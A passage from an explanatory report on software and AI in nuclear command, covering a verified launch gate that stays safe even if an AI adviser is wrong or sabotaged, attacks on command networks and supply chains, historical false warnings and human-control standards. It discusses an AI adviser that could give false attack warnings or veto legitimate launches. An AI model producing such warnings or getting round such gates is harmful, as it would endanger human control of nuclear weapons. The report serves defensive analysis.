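2. People decide what to do. If they decide to act, they operate physical controls that the model cannot reach.
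3. The gate checks the operators' consents, the codes and the state of the weapon system. It sends the signal only if every check succeeds.
4. If an operator withdraws consent or the gate detects a fault, the gate cancels the signal and sends a safing command.

The gate's central rule is the same as the two-consent controller's: G (Send → (A ∧ B)). The model does not appear in this rule, so engineers can prove that the gate follows it while assuming that the model may produce any output, just as Sandia's researchers assume of a broken logic gate. The proof would therefore hold even if the model were completely wrong or sabotaged.

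The proof assumes that the model cannot operate the controls, obtain the codes or change the gate's memory. The Department of the Air Force suggests running separate programs on different single-core processors or under an operating system that strictly separates them. It warns that cores in a multi-core processor generally share memory. The gate also fits another of the department's guidelines, that software should monitor the weapon system's state at all times and permit only allowed changes.

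The separation is harder to maintain when the model's output, such as a list of targets, has to reach the weapon. The gate can check that the list matches the one people approved bit for bit, but it can't check whether they understood it or whether the targets were sensible.

The gate also cannot check whether the model's advice is correct. If the model wrongly reports an attack and the president believes it, the gate will not prevent a launch, because the proved rule covers only whether people consented, not their reasons for consenting.

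Ordinary code could place some limits on the adviser too. For example, a verified program could block any attack warning from the model unless the satellite and radar readings had each passed a fixed threshold. But the sensors could be wrong, and waiting for the radars would leave the president less time to decide.

The LessWrong post suggests that AI should only be able to veto an escalation, never begin one. The Air Force similarly allows software to send safing commands on its own. However, a model with veto power can also block a legitimate launch.

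Under the current rules, the gate would probably need an NSCCA. The adviser might need no nuclear certificate, because the Air Force's exemption for mission-planning software could extend to a model whose advice people only read. The gate would then get the strictest checks, although the adviser would be more likely to produce a false warning.

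## Attacks on nuclear command software

A verified gate protects a weapon from a faulty AI adviser only as long as nobody alters the gate, steals its codes or corrupts the tools that built it. Safety engineers deal mostly with accidents, while security engineers face attackers who look for failures that would almost never happen by chance and cause them deliberately. Gebara (2026), testifying to Congress for the US Air Force, listed rivals' advances in cyber capabilities among the developments that make sudden strategic shifts more likely.

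### Why long odds do not stop an attacker

If bit errors are independent, the eight-bit pattern for "safe" has about a 10^-36 chance of turning into "prearmed". That probability doesn't apply to an attacker who can write to that part of the memory, because they could change the six bits that differ all at once.

A checksum is a short number calculated from a message, which lets the receiver detect accidental garbling but not forgery. A randomly garbled message passes a 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion tries. But anyone can calculate the correct checksum for an altered message, so a forged message can pass every time. A message authentication code is similar, but calculating it also requires a secret key. Without the key, a forger has to guess, and each guess at a 128-bit code has about one chance in 3.4 × 10^38 of being correct.

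The Department of the Air Force's software manual requires software that reads critical data from a disc or portable drive to detect and correct ordinary errors. If the drive is rewritable and leaves the weapon system's control, the data also needs encryption, a digital signature or a complex hash to reveal tampering.

If two safeguards share a flaw, the second also adds almost no protection against an attacker, because someone who defeats one can probably defeat the other in the same way.

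### Forged orders

An attacker might try to make a crew or a weapon accept an order that the president never gave. The main defence is to combine encryption, which hides a message's contents, with authentication, which shows who sent it and that nobody has changed it. The Department of the Air Force requires the receiver to authenticate the sender of any critical signal that travels by radio, or over any link outside the weapon system's immediate control. This matters even on encrypted links, because encryption alone does not always reveal a change.

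Authentication shows that the sender held the right key but not that they had the authority to use it, so a stolen key or a disloyal insider remains a danger. For launch orders, locked safes and the requirement that several people take part reduce that danger.

### False data in warning systems

The defence against false warning data is the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must detect an attack. Infrared satellites and ground radars work on different physical principles, so one natural cause is unlikely to produce false readings in both. An attacker would have to interfere with both consistently and at the right times.

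The rule is weaker if both streams of data pass through the same network, program or display, because an intruder there could alter both, even if the sensors are independent. An intruder could also hide a real attack. Authentication would show that the data came from the satellite's ground station, but would not catch a change made inside the station before the data was sent.

An intruder in the warning network might do harm without faking a convincing attack. If leaders learned during a crisis that someone had been inside the network, they might stop trusting a correct report that no attack was coming.

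### The supply chain

An attacker could also corrupt a compiler, a chip or a subcontractor's code years before a weapon enters service. The Department of the Air Force therefore requires developers to buy compilers and similar tools in ways that keep malicious code out. One way is the "blind buy", in which the supplier cannot tell that the customer builds nuclear weapons and so cannot corrupt only the copy meant for a weapon programme. The Air Force's nuclear safety branch can also reject tools or suppliers based on threat data. Developers may use open-source or commercial software only if they can obtain the source code and review it fully, although some operating systems follow separate rules.

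A blind buy does not protect against a flaw that the supplier sends to every customer. The programme office also does not have to arrange an independent check of some software that controls essential systems in weapon facilities, provided the software has been commercially available for at least five years and the facility uses it as intended. Customers may find bugs in that time, but attackers can also use it to study the program.

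Secure boot protects the software each time a system starts. A key or small program fixed in the hardware, called the root of trust, checks the digital signature on the first program to load. Each program then checks the next, and any program with an invalid signature does not run. The system must also assume that a program has failed to load until it receives confirmation that the program loaded correctly.

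Secure boot confirms only that the software is the approved version. If a saboteur gets a flaw past the reviewers, the system will load the flawed code like any other approved code. Only checks before approval, such as the NSCCA's search for sabotage, can catch the flaw.

### Cutting the links

Nuclear command systems must work at all times, including during and after an attack on the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. Encryption does not protect against an enemy jamming a radio link or destroying a relay station. The defence against such attacks is to have several routes for the same order, including aircraft.

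The Navy is upgrading its E-6B aircraft to keep them flying until fiscal year 2038. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon requested $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2026 to modernise TACAMO, the mission of relaying orders to submarines. A new aircraft, the E-130J, will carry out only that mission. The Pentagon is still studying the future of Looking Glass, the airborne command post that can take over if ground command centres are lost.

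Extra routes help only if they fail separately. Suppose an order can take any of three routes, and an enemy has a 10 percent chance of cutting each one. If the routes are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that an attacker can disable all three through a flaw in software they share, the chance of losing them all rises to about 1.1 percent. Adding a fourth route that uses the same software would lower it only to about 1.01 percent, while removing the shared flaw would return it to 0.1 percent.

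Some safety rules could help an attacker who wants to stop a launch. The Department of the Air Force requires software to stop all critical signals and return to a safe state if it detects an unauthorised change to its running code. This is the right response to an attempted unauthorised launch, but an attacker who can trigger it, even with a false alarm, could disable the weapon without breaking any codes. Leaders who fear losing their communication links may also feel pressure to launch early.

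### What auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined cybersecurity at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). This agency is part of the Department of Energy and builds the warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) compared its work with six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for risks and monitoring them continuously:

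- In ordinary computing, which includes weapon design, NNSA had fully adopted four practices and its contractors three.
- In factory machines and building controls, NNSA had fully adopted none.
- In computers inside weapons or connected to them, NNSA had adopted or started most of the practices, but had no strategy for the threats specific to weapons.

Three of the seven site contractors did not believe their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. NNSA has since carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations. It wrote a strategy for the computers in weapons in September 2023 and issued a new cybersecurity directive a year later. Most of the recommendations called for plans, rules or clearer responsibilities, so completing them does not show that the weapons can withstand an attack.

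GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that NNSA estimated its sites could have hundreds of thousands of factory and building systems, including about 46,000 at the Kansas City plant. Most sites had picked a single system or component to assess first, and one assessment could take up to a year. NNSA had not officially defined the computing systems inside weapons or estimated how many existed. Its exercises had also shown that it lacked realistic models of the threats to its weapons.

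In an undated summary still online in August 2026, GAO says that efforts to find and reduce cyber risks to specific weapons and manufacturing equipment are in the early stages, though this may repeat the 2023 finding. GAO also says that NNSA has not fully implemented a programme against insider threats that it started in 2014.

GAO's findings on modernising nuclear command are older and less relevant to hacking. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* describes one review of the Air Force's share, which is about 70 percent of the Pentagon's nuclear command systems. GAO examined the six most expensive programmes and found that the Air Force had improved its understanding of the short-term needs of its 62 component systems. The review covered upkeep and acquisition and did not test whether anyone could break into the systems.

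A direct assessment may come from the DoD Office of Inspector General, which opened an audit in January 2026 of how effectively the Pentagon reduces cyber risks to high-risk nuclear command systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026).

Delays elsewhere also affect security because they keep old equipment in service longer. According to Defense Daily's *GAO*, the Air Force is still restructuring the programme for Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman, after a severe cost overrun.

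### Old hardware and isolation

Old equipment might be safer because attackers cannot reach it over the internet. The best-known example is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries messages to US nuclear forces. In 2016 GAO reported that the system ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s, and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in 2019. That year, the commander of the unit that maintained the system told the news site C4ISRNET that its age made it secure, because nobody can hack a machine without an internet address.

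The lack of an internet connection protected the system, not the age of its disks. The system still had no internet address after the Air Force replaced the disks, and a new computer without a connection would have the same advantage.

Isolation also has limits, because people still have to bring in data and updates. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet. It could spread on portable drives. The Department of the Air Force addresses this risk with rules for write-once discs that carry critical software. Developers must use a fresh disc, record it in one session and close it so that nobody can add anything. They must then compare the disc with the original bit for bit, using different software from the program that wrote the disc.

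There is better evidence that simple hardware is safer. NNSA officials told GAO that older warheads, such as the W78, generally contain little computing that is at risk, while newer designs due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. The officials based this on preliminary reviews that they had only begun to document, but it makes sense because a weapon with less software gives an attacker less to exploit.

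Designers could build a small, simple controller from modern chips that prevent data from being run as code and check signatures at start-up, which a computer from the 1970s may be unable to do. Old hardware may also lack the speed or memory for newer encryption. The case for keeping old hardware is therefore fairly weak, unless its replacement would add connections and features that the mission does not need.

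### Certification against patching

Commercial software companies often fix a flaw within days through continuous delivery, in which developers release small updates frequently and automated tests approve each one. Attachment 2 of the Department of the Air Force's manual bans continuous delivery for operational nuclear-critical software and for anything else that needs an NSCCA or the less strict NSATE. Such software may enter service only as a complete, certified release.

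The Department of the Air Force gives two main reasons against continuous delivery. It would bypass the independent checkers, because it relies on the developers' tests alone. And components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, so nobody can certify one changed component by itself. The department notes that regulators of aircraft and nuclear power plants also require independent checks.

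A slow update process also gives some protection against attack. Anyone who can quickly send a fix to every weapon could sabotage them the same way. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had hidden malicious code in routine updates to Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds, and that thousands of organisations had installed the updates.

Lengthy checking and certification keep known flaws in service longer. On average, the number of known but unfixed flaws equals the rate of discovery multiplied by the time each fix takes to reach the weapon. If engineers find two flaws a year and each fix takes 18 months to write, check and certify, about three known flaws will be unfixed at any time. If AI tools raise the rate of discovery to 20 a year and each fix still takes 18 months, there will be about 30.

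Figures for nuclear software are not public, but flaws in other software are being found faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers increasingly use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In a British pilot project, AI found hundreds of potential issues in government code. The effect on nuclear software may be smaller or temporary, because a small program that seldom changes has a limited number of flaws, and an attacker may be unable to reach some of them.

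Certification can also delay a fix if the checkers find a nuclear safety issue late. The safety branch may reject a release with a known issue, and the old version then stays in service while developers correct the new one, even if the old version has worse flaws. Attachment 2 does not set out a faster route for urgent security fixes to nuclear-critical software.

It does let programme offices use continuous delivery for the rest of the weapon system, under strict conditions:

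1. The critical software runs on a separate processor or in a memory partition that the operating system enforces.
2. It accepts no data or commands from the frequently updated software.
3. It sends out status reports automatically, over a physically one-way link, and does not answer requests.
4. The other software cannot decrypt critical signals.
5. Automated tests of the connections run before every release.

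The third condition matters because a request is an input and could carry an attack. Independent checkers review the design and the release process at the start, so the office does not need a new certificate for each update. The safety branch can still order a new NSCCA if many small changes accumulate.

This arrangement eases the conflict only for software outside the critical part. Designers can reduce the remaining conflict by keeping the critical part small and using proofs that engineers can rerun after a change, but an independent reviewer would still have to check the result.

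### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. It did so after AI companies privately reported previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

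Anthropic and OpenAI then said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

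CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "valid" and confirmed that it concerns algorithms in current use. Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards on 30 November. Outside experts judged that attack far from practical, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

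No public source ties the weaknesses to nuclear systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that the NSA's advice covers all national security systems, a category that includes military command and control and weapons equipment. Nuclear command falls within that category, but this does not mean any nuclear link uses a weakened algorithm.

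The weaknesses are probably in public-key cryptography, because that is what the newer standards replace. It lets two parties communicate securely, or check a digital signature, without first sharing a secret. Launch crews check an order by comparing its codes with codes already in their safe. Because this check depends on a shared secret, it might well survive a failure of public-key methods. Secure boot, however, usually depends on public-key signatures, so if nuclear systems use an affected algorithm, the software loaded into them might be at greater risk than the orders sent to them.

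The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An old launch order would be little help in forging a new one once the codes had changed, but stolen war plans could remain sensitive for years.

New national security equipment must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order has moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. MeriTalk reports that signatures on built-in software and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The NSA therefore wants buyers to insist on enough processing power and memory for future algorithms, and to plan to replace hardware where necessary.

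Adding new encryption to nuclear-critical software would mean certifying it again. Moving a program to a different processor or rebuilding it with changed tools normally requires the same level of independent checking as before, even if the program's own code stays the same. The NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*. A warning or command link cannot be fully isolated, because it has to stay connected to work.

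## False warnings from working systems

The best-known false warnings of nuclear attack came from equipment that was mostly working as designed, and no attacker caused any of them. Whether better software would have prevented each one depends on whether the fault lay in the code, the hardware, the requirements, the procedures or people's interpretation of a correct reading.

### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

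In the autumn of 1960, a new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) dates the alarm to 5 October and puts the reported certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent. *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* (Stone and Banner), written for the laboratory that helped design the radar, gives the date as 6 September, but most other accounts say October.

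The radar at Thule had detected the Moon. A radar works out an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return. An echo from a missile at the edge of Thule's range, 4,800 km away, takes about 0.03 seconds, while one from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent many more pulses. If the equipment matched the echo to one of these, the Moon would appear much nearer than it was.

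The radar site sent its warnings to NORAD automatically, but NORAD had to telephone the site before alerting the president or the bombers. An Air Force captain at Thule suspected a malfunction and asked for time to check. The captain switched off the transmitter in the sector causing the alarms, saw the echoes stop and correctly concluded that they came from the Moon. Echoes from real missiles would have stopped too, so the clue was probably that these took two or three seconds to stop. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* instead credits Brainerd Holmes, an engineer, with recognising the cause from a description over the telephone.

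The contractor, RCA, proposed a software-like test for Moon echoes that would have removed most of the false alarms. Stone and Banner's laboratory found that changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds would remove all of them, because the radar would already be receiving on another frequency when an echo came back from the Moon.

The false warning came from a fault in the requirements. Borning writes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that nobody had thought about the Moon when specifying how the system should act. A program could have met that specification and still reported an attack.

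### Exercise data at NORAD, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed an all-out Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes an account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official. At three in the morning, an aide called President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that about 250 missiles were on their way. The aide then called back to say the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alert, though the president was not on board.

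Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. According to the Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the alarm to faulty procedure, which is probably right, but a coding error may have helped the test data reach the live display.

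The underlying weakness was that NORAD tested software on its live warning system. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm, NORAD got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million.

*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the exercise data on the display as an unmistakable picture of a full-scale attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that it was very probably a false alarm. However, according to a later National Security Archive summary, NORAD concluded eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens that an attack was under way. If the summary is correct, the officers' account was too reassuring.

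### A 46-cent chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and bomber crews started their engines. The display then cleared and showed land-based missiles, and after that the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructs these events for the Senate.

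A chip had failed in the machine that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD sent messages continuously in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failed chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so that "000" could become "002" or "200". Borning points out that the messages had none of the standard protections against such errors. NORAD also had no display showing what it was sending.

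Within minutes the officers at every command post decided that the data was wrong. The sensors' own feeds showed no missiles, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. NORAD left the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. Three days later the equipment produced a second false alarm, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

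The fault began in hardware, but software could have stopped it. NORAD afterwards added an error-detecting code to its messages, as well as programs that compared each outgoing message with the original data. The comparison was needed because if the code was calculated after the chip had changed a zero, it would have matched the wrong number. NORAD also replaced the line-test messages with ones that had no field for the number of missiles, so a garbled test message could no longer look like an attack even if the other checks failed.

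### Sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Public accounts depend mainly on the later recollections of Soviet officers, especially Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at the control centre near Moscow. These accounts attribute the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the system misclassified as rocket plumes. Petrov reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars detected no missiles.

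If sunlight reflected off clouds caused the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, the main fault was in the requirements for telling a rocket plume from reflected light. A program that followed those requirements exactly would have raised the same alarm. The Soviet Union later added satellites that viewed the launch areas from a different angle.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw that its path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how seriously Russian commanders took the warning.

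Here the radar correctly detected a rocket launch. The failure was in passing on the notice and interpreting the track, and a more reliable radar program would have reported the same rocket.

### Alarms nobody remembers

These five cases are a poor sample because they are famous, but Hart and Goldwater's figures for everyday alarms also suggest that most false warnings come from working systems. In the 18 months to June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. They held another 3,703 routine conferences because sensors had picked up some other physical event or staff had changed the sensors' settings. NORAD officials thought that computers or communications equipment sent false information only two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980.

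The more serious alarms also had mixed causes. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the west coast reported with high confidence that a missile would land off Oregon, but it had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The duty officer did not raise the alarm further because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing, according to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo by Brzezinski's military assistant (Odom, 1979). In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the possible impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

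Of these alarms, the one in June 1978 came closest to being a plain software error. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) reports that NORAD traced the seven-minute alert to "a computer mistake" in a radar system but was still collecting the details. The mistake could have been in the code, the data or the hardware. That radar would have been one of the last sensors to detect an incoming missile, so its warning was implausible when the earlier sensors had detected nothing.

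GAO judged that the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable, but thought that alarms like the one in March 1980 could happen again because no system can cover every exception.

### What a second sensor adds

Many of these alarms ended when people checked another source and found no confirmation. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this check works and how it can fail.

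Suppose that on any given day the chance of an attack is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. If *p* is the chance of an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the chance that a warning is right is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Over 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,099 warnings, about 1 percent, would be right, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

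With a second, independent sensor of the same quality, the system could count only warnings from both. The two would detect about 98 of the attacks. They would both give a false alarm on the same day with probability *f*², or once in 100 million days. So 98 out of 99 joint warnings, or about 99 percent, would be right.

Finally, suppose a shared fault, such as exercise data entering a computer that handles both sensors, triggers both once in a hundred thousand days. This adds 1,000 false alarms, and the chance that a joint warning is right falls to 98 in 1,099, or about 9 percent.

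Better code can improve different parts of this calculation, with very different results:

| Change to the two sensors with a shared fault | Chance that a joint warning is right |
|---|---|
| No change | 9% |
| Each sensor gives a tenth as many independent false alarms | 9% |
| Both sensors detect every attack | 9% |
| The shared fault becomes ten times rarer | 49% |

Once a shared fault dominates, better code inside each sensor hardly matters. Fixing the shared computer's code could help a great deal, but only if coding errors cause most of the shared faults. If they cause 90 percent, removing them raises the figure from 9 to 49 percent. If they cause 10 percent, the figure rises only to about 10 percent, because faults from other sources, such as exercise data and failed chips, remain.

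The same arithmetic applies in a crisis, when people think an attack is more likely. If the chance of an attack rises to one in a thousand, a warning from a single sensor is right about 91 percent of the time. The sensor gives as many false alarms as before, but people have more reason to believe them.

### Where independence breaks down

In 1979 and 1980, NORAD's equipment was the shared point of failure. A simulated attack could include simulated readings from both satellites and radars, so a display could appear to satisfy the two-sensor rule without real data from either. People caught both errors because they could check sensor data that had not passed through the faulty part of the system.

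Hart and Goldwater explain that only the satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four main command posts. Every other sensor, including the radars that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. The other command posts therefore could not see the confirming radar data for themselves.

Adding more sensors of the same kind also gives less protection than one might expect. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a system that could launch about 50 missiles on the evidence of several infrared satellites, without waiting for radar. He calculated that random signals would almost never match the 20-digit launch code. Borning accepts the calculation but calls it misleading because it leaves out everything else that could go wrong. Satellites in different positions might not all see the same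 reflected sunlight, but they could share a flawed rule for recognising missiles.

Published models cover more than whether a single warning is correct. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compares four policies, ranging from launching on warning to launching only after a warhead has landed. For each policy, it calculates the probability of an accidental nuclear strike and the probability of being unable to respond because the command system fails or the attack destroys some of the forces. The model also includes the locks on the weapons and a rough estimate of which forces would survive.

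The invented example shows this trade-off. Requiring a warning from both sensors cuts false alarms from 10,000 to about 1,000, even with the shared fault, but doubles the share of attacks missed from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. This is the same conflict between "always" and "never", although better software can sometimes reduce both kinds of error.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) uses a graphical model of the early-warning system. Any such model needs a probability for each failure, but there is little basis for assigning probabilities to shared faults. Before 1979, for example, an analyst could hardly have estimated how often exercise data would reach the live display.

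### Leveson's case for simplicity

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a more general reason to distrust such estimates in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019). She argues that accidents in complex systems full of software are as likely to come from design flaws as from failed components, though traditional safety analysis assumes the latter. A system can be unsafe even when every component meets its requirements, because the requirements may be wrong or the components may interact in ways nobody planned for.

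One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced brief false signals when they deployed during descent, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs and software had both worked as specified.

In a Navy test, a pilot aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft in front and fired, as instructed. An antenna blocked the dummy missile's path. The software was designed to switch to a better-positioned missile if the chosen one was badly placed, so it fired a live one.

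Leveson recommends removing unnecessary complexity and, if necessary, giving up some functions. Leveson argues that past designers prevented accidental detonations by using simple mechanical devices and keeping software away from them. Leveson would use hardware instead of software where engineers can be surer of the hardware, and would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. But Leveson accepts that designers can no longer avoid software in critical functions, so calls for better methods of analysing whole systems.

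NORAD's history supports the warning about complexity. GAO counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in NORAD's warning system. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed to process live data, so programmers had to write more complicated software. GAO found no evidence that the purchasing process caused the false alarms, but it did find that outgoing messages lacked enough software checks. Four years later, it reported that false events continued and that the software was hard to change.

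Some of the remedies that worked added complexity. Removing the missile numbers from line-test messages made the system simpler, but comparing every outgoing message with its source added code, and changing the frequency at Thule made the radar more complicated. A simpler design would have helped most in 1979, when testing and live warning ran on the same computer.

### What an exact specification would have caught

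Supporters of formal methods can accept much of Leveson's argument and still disagree about what follows. Engineers have to write a requirement exactly before they can prove anything about it, and this often exposes the gap. Some of Leveson's own evidence fits this reply. In 2005, analysts used a method based on Leveson's theory to study the US missile defence system, looking for ways it could launch an interceptor by accident. They found several, including these:

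- If an operator turned off every rule for dropping old radar tracks, the system would treat a past threat as current. One mistaken command could then enable firing with nothing to shoot at.
- A command meant for a simulator could reach a live launch station in the short interval before the system noticed that somebody had switched them.
- The commands to enable and disable firing travelled by different channels, so they could arrive in the wrong order.

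The analysts used a diagram of who controls what rather than mathematical proof. A model checker could also find problems like these, as long as its model includes the channels, settings and operators.

The 1980 alarm is the easiest to catch this way. The rule for the message system could have been:

G (Sent > 0 → Detected > 0)

A message may report missiles only when the analysis computer has detected some. If the model allowed a chip to give any output, as Sandia's models of damaged circuits do, a model checker would quickly find a case where the message reported two missiles and the computer had detected none. Engineers who proved only that the code worked on working hardware would have missed this case.

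A specification to prevent the 1979 false warning would require that every missile shown on a live display be based on data from a live sensor. Anyone trying to prove that the system met this requirement would have had to explain what kept the test software's output off the display. They would probably have concluded that they needed a separate computer for testing, which NORAD had already requested. The specification would have strengthened NORAD's case for the computer, but NORAD would still have needed the funding.

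The false warning caused by the Moon would have been harder to prevent, because engineers would have had to think of the Moon before they could write a rule about it. But to prove that the radar measured distances correctly, they would have had to assume that each echo returns before the radar sends another pulse that could be mistaken for its source. Seeing that assumption written down might have led someone to ask what objects farther away could return an echo.

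Formal methods would have helped less with the false warning in 1983, because engineers cannot define every pattern of light that resembles a missile. They could have required a second satellite at a different angle to confirm a launch, but only if they had known that one viewpoint was unreliable. In 1995, the radar crews had not received the notice that contained the missing information.

Borning doubts that anyone can foresee every circumstance a complex warning system will meet, and would trust such a system only after long use in real conditions. Engineers learned that the Moon could cause a false warning in this way, during the Thule radar's first phase of operation. But nobody can try out a system in a real nuclear crisis beforehand, so an exact specification is still useful, even though it will be incomplete.

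The table separates two kinds of improvement: code proved to match the specification its designers already had, and a new, exact specification of the whole warning system.

| Alarm | Where the fault lay | What stopped it | Would proved code have prevented it? | Would an exact specification have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Requirements | A telephone call and a test of the radar | No | Possibly, by exposing the assumption about distant echoes |
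| Exercise data, 1979 | Procedure, and no barrier between testing and live warning | No launches on other warning systems | Unclear, because nobody reproduced the failure | Probably |
| Chip, 1980 | Hardware, and missing checks on messages | No launches on the sensors' own feeds, and inconsistent numbers | No | Very probably, if the model included failed chips |
| Sunlight, 1983 | Requirements | Petrov's judgement, with no confirmation from radar | No | Probably not |
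| Research rocket, 1995 | Procedure and interpretation | Further tracking of the rocket | No | No, unless it also covered launch notices |

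## The rule that a human must decide

People stopped the false warnings of 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983 by doubting the equipment and looking for other evidence. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons or said they support the principle. Most of these pledges cover the decision to use a weapon, but only some also cover the information a leader uses to make it.

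### What counts as human control

Since 2012, the Pentagon has defined a human in the loop as a person who must select and authorise attacks on specific targets. In nuclear policy, the term often has a looser meaning: nothing happens until a person approves it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* contrasts both with full automation, in which people have no part.

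Meaningful human control is a more demanding idea, but states have not agreed on a definition. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), summarise what states told the United Nations about autonomous conventional weapons. Operators should have enough information about the weapon and the situation, and should be able to:

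- exercise judgement;
- limit the weapon's tasks and targets, and how long, where and on what scale it operates;
- change its mission;
- interrupt it or switch it off.

American officials prefer the standard in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Supporters of this wording think "in the loop" is misleading because it suggests that someone controls a weapon continuously from launch to impact.

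### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI system reports an attack and shows the president a single option, which the president approves after two minutes. A human is in the loop because nothing launches without approval, but the control is hardly meaningful, since the president cannot compare alternatives or question the evidence. The existing American procedure might not give the president meaningful control either, even without AI, because the president may have only a few minutes to hear the briefing and decide. Removing the AI would therefore not make the control meaningful unless the president also had more time.

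In another case, the president signs an order in advance: if sensors detect nuclear explosions on American soil and the capital stops responding, a computer is to launch the missiles. Months later, the computer determines that both conditions are met and launches. The government could claim that a human was in the loop, because the president chose the targets and authorised the attack. But nobody judged whether the sensors were right, which is how people caught the earlier false alarms.

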